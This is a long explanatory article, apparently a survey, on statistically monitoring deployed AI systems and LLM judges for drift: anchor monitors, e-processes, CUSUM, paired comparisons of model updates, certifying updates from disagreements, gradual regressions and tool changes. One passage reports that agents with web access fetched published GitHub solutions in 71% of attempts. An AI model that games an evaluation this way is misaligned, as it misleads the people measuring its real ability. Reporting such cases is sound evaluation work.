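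The harsh change is the better test. Li ran 60 streams in which only the judge changed and 60 in which the system also got worse, and counted "judge" as the correct verdict in both sets.

| Guard window | "System" verdicts, HelpSteer2 | "System" verdicts, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

With the longest window, the rule gave the intended verdict in 110 of 120 HelpSteer2 streams and in every TL;DR stream. Li writes that the TL;DR result was 240 of 240, but the published counts add up to 120. Attribution was easier on TL;DR because the stricter prompt lowered scores more, by 0.10 to 0.23, and the anchors reacted sooner.

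In half of these streams, the system had also become worse, so the verdict "judge" is only partly right. Li chose this rule, reasoning that a changed judge makes the system alarm untrustworthy. A "judge" verdict therefore doesn't show that the system is fine. To check the system, a team that has kept the old answers can have one version of the judge score answers from before and after the alarm.

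A longer window also delays every correct "system" verdict. At 20 tasks a day, collecting 300 items takes 15 days. That seems a long time to leave a regression in place, and many teams would probably start checking the system at the first alarm.

Li proves that if only the system has changed, the chance of wrongly blaming the judge is at most 10%. The paper's conclusion also claims a guarantee against the opposite error, blaming the system for a change in the judge, but Li proves only that this error happens when the system monitor raises an alarm before the anchor monitor does, by more than the guard window. With 50 anchors instead of 200, one anchor score every 20 items instead of every five, and a guard window of 50, the error occurred in 48 to 58 of every 60 streams with a simulated change in the judge. A team that makes its system monitor more sensitive therefore also needs to score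 anchors more often.

### A separate monitor for each kind of task

The system monitor has to detect regressions that may affect only one kind of task, so Li splits new answers by topic and runs a separate e-process for each pairing of topic and scoring criterion, 30 in all for HelpSteer2. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 10%, each e-process must reach a wealth of 300 instead of 10. Because wealth grows exponentially after a change, a threshold 30 times as high takes only about 2.5 times as long to reach.

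In the main experiment, only the helpfulness of creative-writing answers declined. Monitors that pooled all topics never detected the mild version of this decline, even when the main judge scored 30% of the answers. Separate monitors for each topic detected it in about 72% of streams at the same scoring rate.

A cheap judge scores every answer, and the main judge scores only a random 30% to save money. The differences between their scores on that sample correct the cheap judge's average. This correction is essential because the cheap judge overrated specifically the answers that had become worse. Monitors that relied on the cheap judge alone missed the decline in at least 92% of streams.

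The separate monitors still miss many declines in the system. When Li repeated the experiment for 28 pairings of topic and criterion, the share of streams in which they detected a decline ranged from 0% to 100%. It was close to zero for every criterion on math answers, and for complexity and verbosity on every topic.

The arrangement costs about 64% as much as having the main judge score everything. At the prices Li gives, the main judge costs $1.56 per 1,000 answers, so the arrangement saves about 56 cents. A team with 1,000 answers a day might as well have the main judge score them all. In Li's tests, doing so detected the mild decline in 98% of streams and cut the median delay from about 585 items to 327, though a faster system monitor again needs faster anchors. A cheaper version of the arrangement costs 21% as much as scoring everything, but it misses most regressions in the system.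 None of these costs include paying people to score the anchors.

These results all come from one preprint by one author. The two judge changes used real models and prompts, but the streams are simulations that draw repeatedly on the same 1,498 items from each collection. The 60 streams therefore show how the method responds to one particular change, not to 60 different ones. The decline in the system is even more artificial, because Li produced it by selecting answers that the main judge had scored low and the cheap judge had scored high. For the mild version, there were only 21 such answers.

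### What a fixed set of anchors misses

The guarantee depends on knowing the unchanged judge's average gap exactly. Li's experiments met this condition automatically because the simulation reused one stored score from the original judge for each anchor. But a live judge may score the same answer differently on different days.

Suppose the judge's repeated scores for one answer have a standard deviation of 0.1. Scoring 200 anchors once each then gives a baseline with a standard error of 0.1 / √200, or about 0.007. Over enough scores, even an error this small can make the bettor's wealth grow. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.25, the wealth could reach 100 after roughly 12,000 anchor scores, with no change in the judge. At one anchor for every five items, this is about 60,000 items. Scoring every anchor several times at the start would make the baseline more accurate and delay the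 problem.

A change that affects only some kinds of answer is also hard to detect. If a new judge is stricter only about code, and one anchor in ten contains code, the average gap moves by a tenth of the change. A separate bettor for each topic would detect the change sooner, but each would have fewer anchors and a higher threshold.

An unchanged judge can become less accurate too. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) use the term "judge drift" in *PromptOps* for a fixed judge that agrees less with people because the answers it scores have changed. In one experiment, they tuned a judge's prompt on customer conversations with an online shop, then kept its model and prompt fixed from turn 164 to turn 265. After turn 214, they switched to conversations with a different distribution of human ratings, and the judge's median error rose from 0.37 to 0.66 points on a five-point scale. These figures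 come from only three streams, but the effect appeared in some form with all 12 tuning methods they followed through the switch.

Frozen anchors can't reveal this kind of error, because the judge still scores the old answers as it did before. A team also needs people to score a few new answers regularly. If the team adds those answers to the anchor set, it has to measure the average gap again, since the old baseline was measured on a different set.

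### Starting new bets all the time

With most betting strategies, the value of a single e-process slowly falls while nothing changes. After a change, it has to recover that loss before it can reach the threshold. This problem gets worse the longer the e-process runs.

CUSUM's likelihood ratios are also fair bets, and without CUSUM's resets they have the same problem. After 2,000 good tasks like those in the constructed log, a bettor using these ratios would typically need almost 1,800 bad tasks just to bring its wealth back to 1. Adaptive bettors like Li's lose far less because they lower their stakes, but they are slow to raise them again because their averages still include all the old results.

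*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) avoids this by starting a new bettor with a wealth of 1 at every result. Some of these bettors will start just after the change and have no losses to recover. The e-detector adds up all the bettors' wealth. If they all use the same multiplier, this is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with bets in place of likelihood ratios. At each result, it adds 1 to the previous total and then multiplies the sum by that multiplier.

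With the multipliers from the five anchors, the total after each anchor is 1.05, 1.90, 3.77, 6.43 and 10.03, while the single bettor ends with 2.30. Using the richest bettor's money instead of the total gives a form of CUSUM.

However, a total of 10 is much weaker evidence than a single wealth of 10, because each result adds another unit of money to the total. As with Shiryaev–Roberts, a threshold of 10 guarantees an average run length of only ten results.

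The single e-process therefore limits the chance of a false alarm over its whole lifetime, while the e-detector guarantees only an average run length. Shin and colleagues also describe a compromise in which later bettors start with less, so that the starting sums total at most 1. This restores the lifetime limit, but the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. For instance, if bettor number j starts with 1/(j(j + 1)), the bettor who joins at task 2,000 has about one four-millionth and needs some 250 extra tasks to make up for it. That is much better than 1,800, but an e-detector with a run-length guarantee avoids this extra delay.

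A lifetime limit suits a monitor that runs for a few weeks after a release, especially if each alarm triggers an expensive review. For open-ended monitoring, an average run length is usually more practical. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) reports that restarting shortened the delay considerably for a related family of betting methods. Li's anchor monitor doesn't restart and was tested only on changes at item 300, so its delays could be much longer for a judge that changes after a year.

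E-detectors also work where results vary too much to simulate a normal period. Shin and colleagues applied one to eight seasons of games by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that the team's average margin was at most −1 point before the change and that no margin exceeded 80. The detector, set to an average run length of at least 1,000 games, detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

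### Changes that no chosen score captures

All of these monitors track a score chosen beforehand. The score may hardly move if an assistant's answers change in a way it wasn't meant to measure. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a betting method that selects what to measure as the results come in.

Before each new result, the bettor looks at the stream so far, guesses what has changed and picks a measurement that should now be higher. The payoff is the new result's measurement minus the average of that measurement over a calibration set, a small sample collected before monitoring began. Unlike an ordinary test, this one stays valid when the measurement changes partway through, because the bettor commits to each measurement before seeing the next result and never looks at the calibration set.

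In one of their experiments, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. Suppose the bettor stakes 0.5 on each review mentioning it. A review that does multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 1.24, and one that doesn't multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. The average multiplier is 1 before the change and 1.18 after it.

The researchers tried several ways of finding such measurements. In one, they trained a simple classifier on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text or image) to separate older results from newer ones. In another, a language model suggested yes/no questions. On the restaurant reviews, the yes/no questions detected the change faster than any other practical method. A fixed monitor that compared each review with a written description of the change was slower, even though it targeted the right subject.

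They also tested the method on real notes from an AI scribe, software that drafts clinical notes, at the University of California, San Francisco. The vendor had updated its model on February 25, 2026, without disclosing what had changed. All the adaptive monitors detected the change sooner than the fixed ones, and this time embeddings worked better than the yes/no questions, probably because the update had changed the notes in many ways at once. The questions still helped explain the change, which was an improvement. In one stream, the share of drafts with unnecessary non-clinical material fell from 93% to 60%, which fits the rheumatologists' reports that the notes had improved.

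The run-length guarantee is only approximate because the calibration set is finite. With 30 examples, the number Zhou and colleagues used, the estimated 52% in the restaurant case would have a standard error of about nine percentage points. If the calibration set gave 43% instead, the average multiplier would be 1.045 even with no change, and a false alarm could come early. However, in simulations with a target run length of 300, false alarms came at about the same times as for a detector that knew the true average. Longer run lengths probably need more examples, since small errors have more time to accumulate.

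Answering the yes/no questions cost a median of $13.59 for a stream of 250 clinical notes, or about five cents a note. The language model that answers them may also change, which is the original problem again. Zhou and colleagues warn that this would invalidate the false-alarm guarantee, and they leave long-term consistency to future work. A team could use anchors here too, by storing some old notes with human answers to the same questions and regularly retesting the model on them.

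## An announced update: measuring again before trusting old results

The detectors described so far estimate from noisy results whether and when a system changed. A team that replaces its own prompt, or whose provider announces the date of a new model, already knows when the change happens. It needs to find out which of its old measurements still describe the system.

The team records exactly what it runs before and after an announced update, gives the same tasks to both versions, replaces the old capability estimate, and then restarts its drift detector with a new baseline.

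### Recording both versions

Old results may not hold after an update even if the model's name is unchanged, because performance also depends on the harness, the software that decides what the model sees and which tools it can use. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) kept a model's weights fixed and compared two harness configurations. The first supplied the full conversation. The second shortened old tool results as the context filled up and responded when the work stalled or repeated itself. With a tight limit of about 20,000 tokens, the second completely solved 72 of 169 programming tasks, compared with 43 for the first. The tight limit made the harness unusually important, so most harness updates probably matter less.

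The effect of a harness can also depend on the model inside it. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three coding harnesses. With one model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 percentage points below the other two harnesses. With another model, on a set of hard tasks, it scored 14 points above one of those two. A team that changes its model can't assume that its old comparison of harnesses still holds.

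The record should also include settings such as network access. In early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published solution from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the agents' network access, except for the connection to the model.

In *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call such a record a scope fingerprint. It covers the model and its provider, the sampling and routing settings, the harness and tool versions, the data, the scorer, and the resource limits. A team that can't confirm which model a provider is serving marks the model as unverified. Liu and colleagues also keep separate histories for changes to the agent, the scorer and the requirements, so that nobody mistakes the effect of correcting the scorer for an improvement in the agent.

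### The same 500 tasks for both versions

Suppose a team gives 500 tasks to the old and new versions of its system. The old version passes 400 and the new one 385.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 370 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 15 | 85 |

The formula for two halves of a log gives a standard error of 0.026 for the fall of 0.03, so z is about 1.2, well within what chance would produce. But that formula treats the two sets of results as unrelated samples, so its standard error includes variation from one version drawing easier tasks than the other, which can't happen when both get the same tasks.

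McNemar's test removes that luck by looking only at the tasks on which the versions differ. The 370 tasks that both pass and the 85 that both fail add nothing to the difference between the scores. If the update made no difference, each of the other 45 tasks would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like 45 tosses of a fair coin. The number of losses minus the number of gains would then have a standard deviation of √45, which gives

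z = (lost − gained) / √(lost + gained) = (30 − 15) / √45 = 2.2

The exact coin-toss calculation gives a p-value of 0.036. To get the same z from two unrelated sets of tasks, the team would need about 1,900 tasks in each.

The same result follows from the variances. The variance of a difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. Here, the per-task variances add up to 0.337. Both versions tend to fail hard tasks and pass easy ones, so the covariance is large, at 0.124, and the variance of the difference is only 0.089. The 95% interval for the fall in score runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points. The update has probably made the system worse on these tasks, but the team knows only roughly how much worse.

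### Tasks that flip anyway

Some of the 30 lost tasks may reflect random variation between runs rather than lost abilities. Liu and Han measured how often a task's outcome flips between pass and fail when the same system runs again. On 45 hard programming tasks, reruns flipped a median of 13% of outcomes, as many as changing the harness did, while changing the model flipped 26%. On a larger and easier set, reruns of one model flipped 6% to 8%. In the example, 45 of 500 tasks flipped, or 9%, so an unchanged system might have produced nearly as many flips. The evidence for a decline is that losses outnumber gains, 30 to 15.

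A difference that is significant in one run may not be significant when runs are combined. Liu and Han tested three harnesses twice on 445 tasks with the same model. In the first run, the harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, one scored 3.4 points below another (p = 0.024 after correction for multiple comparisons). Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. When a decision matters, it seems wise to run both versions at least twice and average the results for each task.

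Rerunning both versions on all 45 disputed tasks avoids the bias of rerunning only the new version on the 30 lost tasks. The smaller rerun costs less, but the new version will pass some of those tasks by luck, which makes the update look better than it is, while the old version's lucky passes are not rechecked.

Small task sets often miss real differences, even with pairing. Liu and Han calculate that 45 tasks would reveal a 13-point difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, there is an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. Both versions should also run at about the same time. If the old results date from six months ago, changes in websites or software packages may have caused some of the losses.

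### Labelling only the disagreements

In the example, a program could grade all 1,000 answers. If people have to grade them, much of that work is unnecessary. When two versions give the same answer to a question, both are right or both are wrong, so grading that answer doesn't help show which version is better. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, uses this fact to build a test that can certify an update as no worse than the old version, within a stated tolerance.

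The old and new versions answer the same live requests. If they differ on 50 of 10,000, accuracy on those requests can't have fallen by more than 0.5 percentage points, whatever the right answers are. The test computes an upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate for all traffic. With a tolerance of one percentage point, it certifies the update without labels as soon as that limit falls below 1%.

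If the versions disagree more often, people label a random sample of the disagreements. Each labelled case is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so if one disagreement in four gets a label, each label counts four times. The test's interval for the fall in accuracy stays valid under repeated checking, as an e-process does. The test certifies the update if the whole interval lies below the tolerance, and raises an alarm if the whole interval lies above zero. The team must choose which cases to label before it knows whether the answers were right. If it labels a case because a user complained, the estimate is biased and the guarantee no longer holds.

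The savings come from labelling only the requests on which the two versions disagree. Let ρ be the disagreement rate and ε the tolerance. On each request, the difference between the versions is −1, 0 or +1, with a variance of at most ρ, so measuring its average to within about ε takes on the order of ρ/ε² requests. Only a share ρ of those are disagreements, so the number of labels is on the order of ρ²/ε². If the versions disagree on 10% of requests, this takes about a tenth as many labels as labelling every sampled request. Balachandran proves that no valid method can improve on this rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

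Balachandran tested the method by replaying 785 pairs of old and new models, with these results at a tolerance of one point:

- Of 1,672 audits of harmless updates, 56% finished without a single label.
- In the 163 harmless cases where the versions disagreed too often for that, the median was 327 labels, against 2,906 when people labelled every request.
- The test caught 651 of 660 declines of two points or more within 5,000 requests. It raised no false alarm in 2,406 opportunities.

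The disagreement rate alone wasn't enough to tell which updates did harm. Storing weights at lower precision left nearly all answers the same and did almost no harm. Halving the rank of a classifier's weights, also meant to save computation, changed 15% of answers and lowered accuracy by 14 points.

These results are strong, but they cover a narrow kind of task. Most of the pairs were small classifiers, and the 70 pairs of language models had at most 1.4 billion weights and also did classification. The theory excludes open-ended answers scored by a judge. Two versions of an assistant rarely write the same reply word for word, so they would disagree on nearly every request and the method would save little labeling. For a programming agent with automatic tests, labels cost little, and the main expense is running the agent, which the method does not reduce.

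The guarantee also assumes that the requests keep coming from the same distribution. If the traffic drifts during the audit, the difference between the versions may drift with it, and a single interval for the whole audit can exclude the moving average it should contain. Balachandran therefore tried restarting the interval every 2,000 requests. The table gives the share of intervals that excluded the true value, which should be at most 0.05.

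| Simulated drift | One continuing interval | Restarted every 2,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.063 | 0.0001 |
| Sudden bursts | 0.156 | 0.065 |

The improvement under bursts is smaller than it looks, because the first column appears to count whole streams while the second counts windows, and each stream has 20 windows. At an error rate of 0.065 per window, the average stream still contains 1.3 windows with a wrong interval. Balachandran attributes the remaining errors to bursts shorter than a window.

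### A better average with new failures

A team may not want gains on some questions to offset losses on others. If an update to a medical assistant corrects seven answers about billing but breaks three about drug doses, the average score improves, but the update is still unacceptable.

Liu and colleagues, mostly at the consulting firm PwC in China, propose tying requirements to a version. Before testing an update, a team writes a contract that lists mandatory tests, minimum quality levels, permitted users and resource limits. The team decides which old requirements to keep, change or drop, and which new ones to add. If the requirements change later, the team issues a new version of the contract and reports that change separately from any improvement in the system. Each requirement can pass, fail, remain unknown or not be run, and the team doesn't count unknown or unrun requirements as passes.

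Their audits of existing records show why they want this detail. On a task with 100 labelled user intents, replacing the model raised the score from 75 to 79. The new model corrected seven of the old one's errors but made three new ones. On financial questions, each asked three times, a replacement lost 17 correct answers out of 300 and gained 12. An attempted repair then fixed eight wrong answers and broke ten right ones.

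The intent audit shows that an average can hide losses, but it is weak evidence that the new model had lost any particular ability. Nobody reran either model, and ten flips in 100 tasks is within the range that Liu and Han saw when they reran programming agents. The overall gain of seven flips to three isn't significant either, because ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time.

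The other audits concern what counts as a success. In a set of 60 synthetic financial reports, five had acceptable numbers but broke rules about identities or dates, although the date rules were in dispute. In a test of shopping agents, usage quotas interrupted 132 of 171 attempts. The agents succeeded on 27, which is 16% of all attempts or 69% of the 39 that weren't interrupted. A team that used the first rate for one version and the second for another would see a large change even if capability had stayed the same.

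Liu and colleagues say that none of these audits tests their procedure, so its benefit remains unproven. The rule that a system must pass every mandatory test also needs care when results vary between runs. If results are independent, a system that passes each of 20 tests 98% of the time will pass all 20 in only about two-thirds of runs. Repeating each test and setting a required pass rate for it would make the outcome depend less on luck.

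### Which estimates to replace, and how to restart

In the 500-task example, the new capability estimate is 77%, with a 95% interval from about 73% to 81%. The team should store it with the record of the new version. Whether more detailed estimates still hold depends on which tasks the new version lost. Suppose 100 of the tasks involve spreadsheets, and the new version lost 12 of these and gained one. The p-value for that split is 0.003, which is still convincing after correcting for five classes of task. On the other 400 tasks, the new version lost 18 and gained 14, with a z of only 0.7.

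The team needs a new estimate for spreadsheets. It has found no change in the rest, but the 90% interval still allows a fall of up to 3.3 points. It can keep the old estimate for the rest if an error of that size wouldn't affect any decision.

A detector left on the old baseline is miscalibrated if the update changed the true rate. For the CUSUM designed for a fall from 0.80 to 0.65, with its threshold at 6.9, a true rate of 0.77 cuts the average run length from about 25,000 tasks to about 2,900.

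To restart CUSUM, the team sets the running total to zero and calculates new scores. To detect a 15-point fall from the new success rate of 0.77, each failure adds 0.50 and each success subtracts 0.22. The team also reruns the simulation that sets the threshold, because the false-alarm rate depends on the success rate. A split-window detector needs a reference window containing only results from after the update.

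The baseline must come from the same stream that the detector monitors. The 77% baseline is right for a detector that monitors these probe tasks, but the success rate on users' tasks may be quite different. Collecting enough live outcomes for a new baseline can take weeks. Until then, the team could lower the old live baseline by the three points measured in the paired comparison and repeat the probe tasks more often.

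### Small losses that add up

Restarting the detector after every update can hide a gradual decline. Suppose each of ten updates lowers the success rate by one point, from 0.80 to 0.70 in all. If each new version's results differ from the previous version's on 9% of 500 tasks, a paired comparison has only about an 11% chance of detecting each loss. The team then adopts the slightly lower rate as its baseline, so the detector never measures the total decline. An adjacent reference window misses a slow decline in the same way, but here the team moves the reference itself.

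Comparing the tenth update with the original version makes the decline obvious. Even if the two now differ on 20% of the tasks, the expected z is 5.

Researchers who compare drugs call this gradual loss bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They set a tolerance of five points on each of two measures: the share of ill patients the software detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. Each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each version only with the last approved one kept accepting them, and both measures ended far below their starting values.

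Balachandran's certificates don't prevent this either. The method can limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate over an unlimited series of updates, and Balachandran says that this rules out bio-creep. But a certificate allows any loss below the tolerance. Ten updates that each lower accuracy by 0.9 points could all receive correct certificates at a tolerance of one point, for a total loss of nine points.

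Comparing each version with the original catches the accumulated loss but doesn't protect later improvements. In another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the software improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved. A policy that compared each version only with the original performed about as badly as approving everything. They propose comparing each candidate with every approved version, from oldest to newest, and stopping at the first comparison it fails. A team that finds this too demanding could keep two references, the original and the best version so far. The error guarantees assume stable data, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for policies that still work when the data shift.

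China's medical-device regulator, the NMPA, compares an updated AI device with the last registered version, even if there have been minor updates since. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, an update based on new training data counts as major, and needs a new submission, if performance differs significantly from the last registration. Manufacturers handle minor updates themselves, and these don't change the reference, so small losses over several updates add up. But significance depends on the size of the test, so a large loss can pass as minor if the test is small.

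If the provider has retired the original version, its stored answers on the fixed tasks are usually enough for comparison with the new version, provided the tasks still work as they did and the same scorer grades both versions' answers.

A fixed set of tasks also becomes a less reliable measure if the team uses it to choose between candidate updates, because the winner will be chosen partly for how well it suits those tasks. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment with GUARD, a method that decides which harness edits to accept by weighing gains against new failures. Always adopting the best candidate in each group lowered accuracy on 236 test tasks from 65.8% to 56.1%, while GUARD reached 66.5%. A separate set of tasks, used only for comparison with the original version, measures the total change more reliably.

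## An unannounced change in tools or environment: recalibrating after an alarm

With an announced update, a team can run the old and new versions on the same tasks. When an outside service changes a tool without notice, the old version is usually gone by the time a detector raises an alarm, and the team has only its log. The team has to estimate when the change happened, decide which old results are still valid, collect enough new ones, and measure the success rate again.

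Many agents now discover and call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which programs called servers offer tools. An official public registry lists these servers. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 snapshots of the registry from April 30 to July 28, 2026, during which it grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. Within 30 days, 11.9% of the servers' records changed, and 3.3% got a new description. Over the whole period, three-quarters of the records never changed, while the 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes.

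Extrapolating from daily changes overestimates how many tools change in a month, because the same few servers change repeatedly. On a typical day, 1.47% of records changed. Compounding that rate over 30 days gives 36%, three times the measured share.

Even so, an agent that depends on several tools is likely to encounter changes. If it uses ten servers that change independently at the average rates, there is about a 72% chance that at least one record changes within 30 days, and about a 29% chance that at least one description does. New servers change more often. In a group that Bharti followed from arrival, the rate fell from 20 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 7 in the tenth week.

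These figures describe registry records, and a live tool can change while its record stays the same. A tool may also work exactly as before under a new version number. Bharti runs a commercial service that scans the registry, but others can check most of the figures using the released data and code.

A team can keep a better record of its own tools by storing a daily fingerprint of each tool's live description and input format. Changes in the fingerprints would make a poor alarm, but once the success rate has fallen, they provide a dated list of tool changes that might have caused the drop.

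### Dating the change

In the constructed log, the agent's success rate falls from 0.80 to 0.65 after task 200. To estimate when the rate changed, a team can calculate the log-likelihood ratio of a model with two success rates to a model with one at every possible split. The table gives this ratio for five splits of the 400 tasks, using the counts expected from the true rates.

| Split after task | Log-likelihood ratio |
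|---|---|
| 150 | 3.5 |
| 180 | 4.7 |
| 200 | 5.7 |
| 220 | 4.6 |
| 250 | 3.3 |

The estimated date is the split with the highest value. The peak is rather flat, because a difference of 1 means only that the results are 2.7 times as likely under one date as under another. Chance easily moves the peak in a real log. Under a standard large-sample approximation, the estimated date has a standard deviation of about 44 tasks, and 95% of estimates fall within about 95 tasks of the true date.

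For an agent that completes 20 tasks a day, that is almost five days in either direction. Ten average servers produce about one record change a week, so a ten-day window would typically contain one or two changes that could be the cause. But a server whose record changes very often could fill the window, and the harmful change may not appear in the registry at all.

The results just before an alarm are a poor guide to the new success rate. Suppose CUSUM's total was last at zero 75 tasks ago and has just reached the threshold of 6.9. Reaching the threshold in that time takes 30 failures, whatever the agent's true success rate is. The observed success rate over those 75 tasks is therefore 0.60, even if the agent still succeeds 80% of the time and the alarm is false.

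The team therefore needs to confirm the alarm with results collected after it. A planned test requires 63 results when the old rate is known, and this agent would take about three days to produce them.

How much a team needs this check depends on the detector's threshold. With an average run length of 1,000 tasks, the agent's detector raises a false alarm about every 50 days. If harmful tool changes happen twice a year, there are nearly four false alarms for every real one. Raising the average run length to 25,000 tasks changes the ratio to about seven real alarms for every false one.

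### When stated probabilities stop matching outcomes

Some systems output a probability that they are right, and those probabilities can become unreliable even if the success rate stays the same. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) introduces PITMonitor, which raises an alarm when the relationship between these probabilities and outcomes changes.

If a model predicts a 90% chance that a job will take at most 30 minutes, and the job takes exactly 30, PITMonitor records 0.9. A model with accurate probabilities produces values spread evenly between 0 and 1. PITMonitor checks only whether the distribution of these values changes, so a model that has always been overconfident does not trigger an alarm, but one that becomes more accurate may.

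The method ranks each new value among all the values so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. A bettor stakes more on the ranks that have come up most often, and the winnings form an e-process, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Farran set that limit at 5%.

After an alarm, PITMonitor calculates, for every possible change point, how much better an uneven distribution fits the ranks after that point than an even one does. It then selects the point with the strongest evidence.

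Farran tested the method on 10,000 simulated streams for each of three kinds of change, with 2,500 results before the change and 2,500 after it. ADWIN, which also needs no known baseline, ran on the same streams.

| Simulated change | PITMonitor's mean delay | Mean error of its estimated date | ADWIN's mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 77 results | 1.2 results | 27 results |
| Gradual, over 500 results | 189 results | 6.8 results | 27 results |
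| Spreading in three stages | 1,919 results | 1,839 results | 115 results |

PITMonitor detected the change in 96.2% of streams and raised a false alarm before it in the other 3.8%. ADWIN was faster, detecting the change in 99.1% of streams and raising a false alarm in 0.9%. However, ADWIN's false-alarm rate applies only to streams of this length, whereas PITMonitor's limit on that rate holds however long monitoring lasts. The Page–Hinkley test raised a false alarm in 99.6% of streams when Farran ran it with a software library's default settings.

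The dates for the first two kinds of change are far more precise than the date in the constructed log, which had a 44-task error. The simulated changes were large, and a numerical outcome carries more information than a pass or a fail. PITMonitor can handle pass/fail results if it breaks ties at random, but its dates would probably be much less precise.

When the change came in stages, the estimated date usually fell near the strongest stage. A team that relied on that date would treat about 1,800 results from an already altered system as if they came from before the change. It therefore seems wise to search the results before that date for an earlier change.

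PITMonitor also becomes less sensitive after a long stable period, because its bets depend on all past ranks and the old pattern outweighs the new one for a long time. Suppose the ranks were spread evenly before the change and all fall in half of the range afterwards. By Farran's formula, with the 100 bins used in the experiments, the expected gain on the next result after 100 new results is 3.7% if the stable period lasted 2,500 results, but only 0.2% if it lasted 50,000.

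Meanwhile the signal fades, because each new value is ranked against a growing number of other new values. Farran suggests using fewer bins or resetting the record of past ranks from time to time. Resetting would not break the false-alarm limit, since the bettor would still commit to each bet in advance. The experiments did not measure how much resetting helps.

### Keeping or discarding the old results

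Suppose a team has 1,000 results from before a change, with a success rate of 0.80, and 100 from after it, with a rate of 0.65. Pooling them gives 865 successes in 1,100 tasks, or 0.786, with a 95% interval of about ±0.02. This estimate looks precise but is far from the current success rate. The new results alone give 0.65 ± 0.09.

If the alarm was false, discarding the old results is a mistake, because the standard error is about 0.013 with the 1,000 old results alone and 0.04, about three times as much, with only the 100 new ones. A compromise is to keep the old success rate but count it as if it came from only 100 results. The table compares the typical (root-mean-square) error of each choice.

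| Estimate based on | Typical error if the rate fell to 0.65 | Typical error if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,100 results | 0.137 | 0.012 |
| 100 new results, with the old ones counted as 100 | 0.079 | 0.021 |
| 100 new results only | 0.048 | 0.040 |

The best choice depends on the size of the change. Pooling has the smaller typical error when the true change is less than one standard error of the difference between the two blocks (0.042 here). For a fall of 0.15, using only the new results is better after about ten tasks. For a fall of 0.03, pooling is better until the team has more than 200 new results.

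The team doesn't know the true size of the change, so it should keep the old results on file and review the choice as new ones arrive. Some changes also reverse. Bharti counted 778 cases where a server disappeared from the registry and came back. Its record was unchanged in all but 43 of them, which suggests brief outages. After such an outage, the old results describe the agent again.

Dating the change too early is worse than dating it too late, because it biases the estimate. If a team dates the change 50 tasks too early, it mixes 50 better results from before the change with the 100 new ones, which raises the estimate from 0.65 to 0.70. If it dates the change 50 tasks too late, it loses half of its new results and the standard error rises from 0.048 to 0.067, but the estimate remains unbiased. Starting the new sample at the alarm is safer still, because it excludes the unusually bad run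 that triggered the alarm.

### Separate estimates and gradual forgetting

Old results remain useful for tasks that the change did not affect. *CADMAS-CTX* (Qiao, 2026) describes a team of agents that assigns tasks using a separate success estimate for each combination of agent, skill and type of task. The type depends on the task's difficulty, whether its steps depend on one another, and whether it needs tools. If one tool breaks, a team with estimates like these can discard the results for tasks that use the tool and keep the rest.

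Splitting the log this way leaves fewer results for each estimate, so Qiao subtracts half a standard deviation from each estimate before comparing agents. Suppose one agent has succeeded at 80 of 100 tasks and another at 4 of 4, and each estimate starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The second agent has the higher estimate (0.83 against 0.79), but after the subtraction the first agent scores higher (0.77 against 0.76) and gets the task.

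Qiao's simulation introduced new types of task on which the specialists had no record and a generalist was the better choice. The method chose the wrong agent in 13.6% of these cases without the penalty and in none with it.

Qiao also ran real models. Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 91.2% and 89.5% of easy programming tasks, but on 38.0% and 56.5% of hard ones. On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for AI assistants, a team of GPT-4o agents succeeded on 44.2% of tasks with separate estimates and 38.1% with one estimate per skill. On the hardest level, the rates were 18.0% and 5.1%.

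The published sizes of the three GAIA levels (54, 25 and 86 tasks) can't be right, because the team would have needed more than 25 successes on the middle level to reach 44.2% overall. Swapping the last two sizes makes the figures consistent, but then the gain on the hardest level was measured on only 25 tasks.

These comparisons concern lasting differences between types of task. Changes over time raise another problem. Qiao's update rule gives every past result the same weight, so it pools old and new results within one type of task, as in the 0.786 example. The penalty offers little protection because it is only about 0.006 after 1,000 results.

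A common remedy is gradual forgetting, in which the system multiplies its stored counts by a number such as 0.99 before adding each new result. The next table shows calculated results for the two rules under three kinds of change, assuming the agent completes 20 tasks a day.

| Change in the true success rate | Estimate with equal weights | Estimate with 1% forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden fall from 0.80 to 0.65 after 1,000 tasks, measured 100 tasks later | 0.786 | 0.705 |
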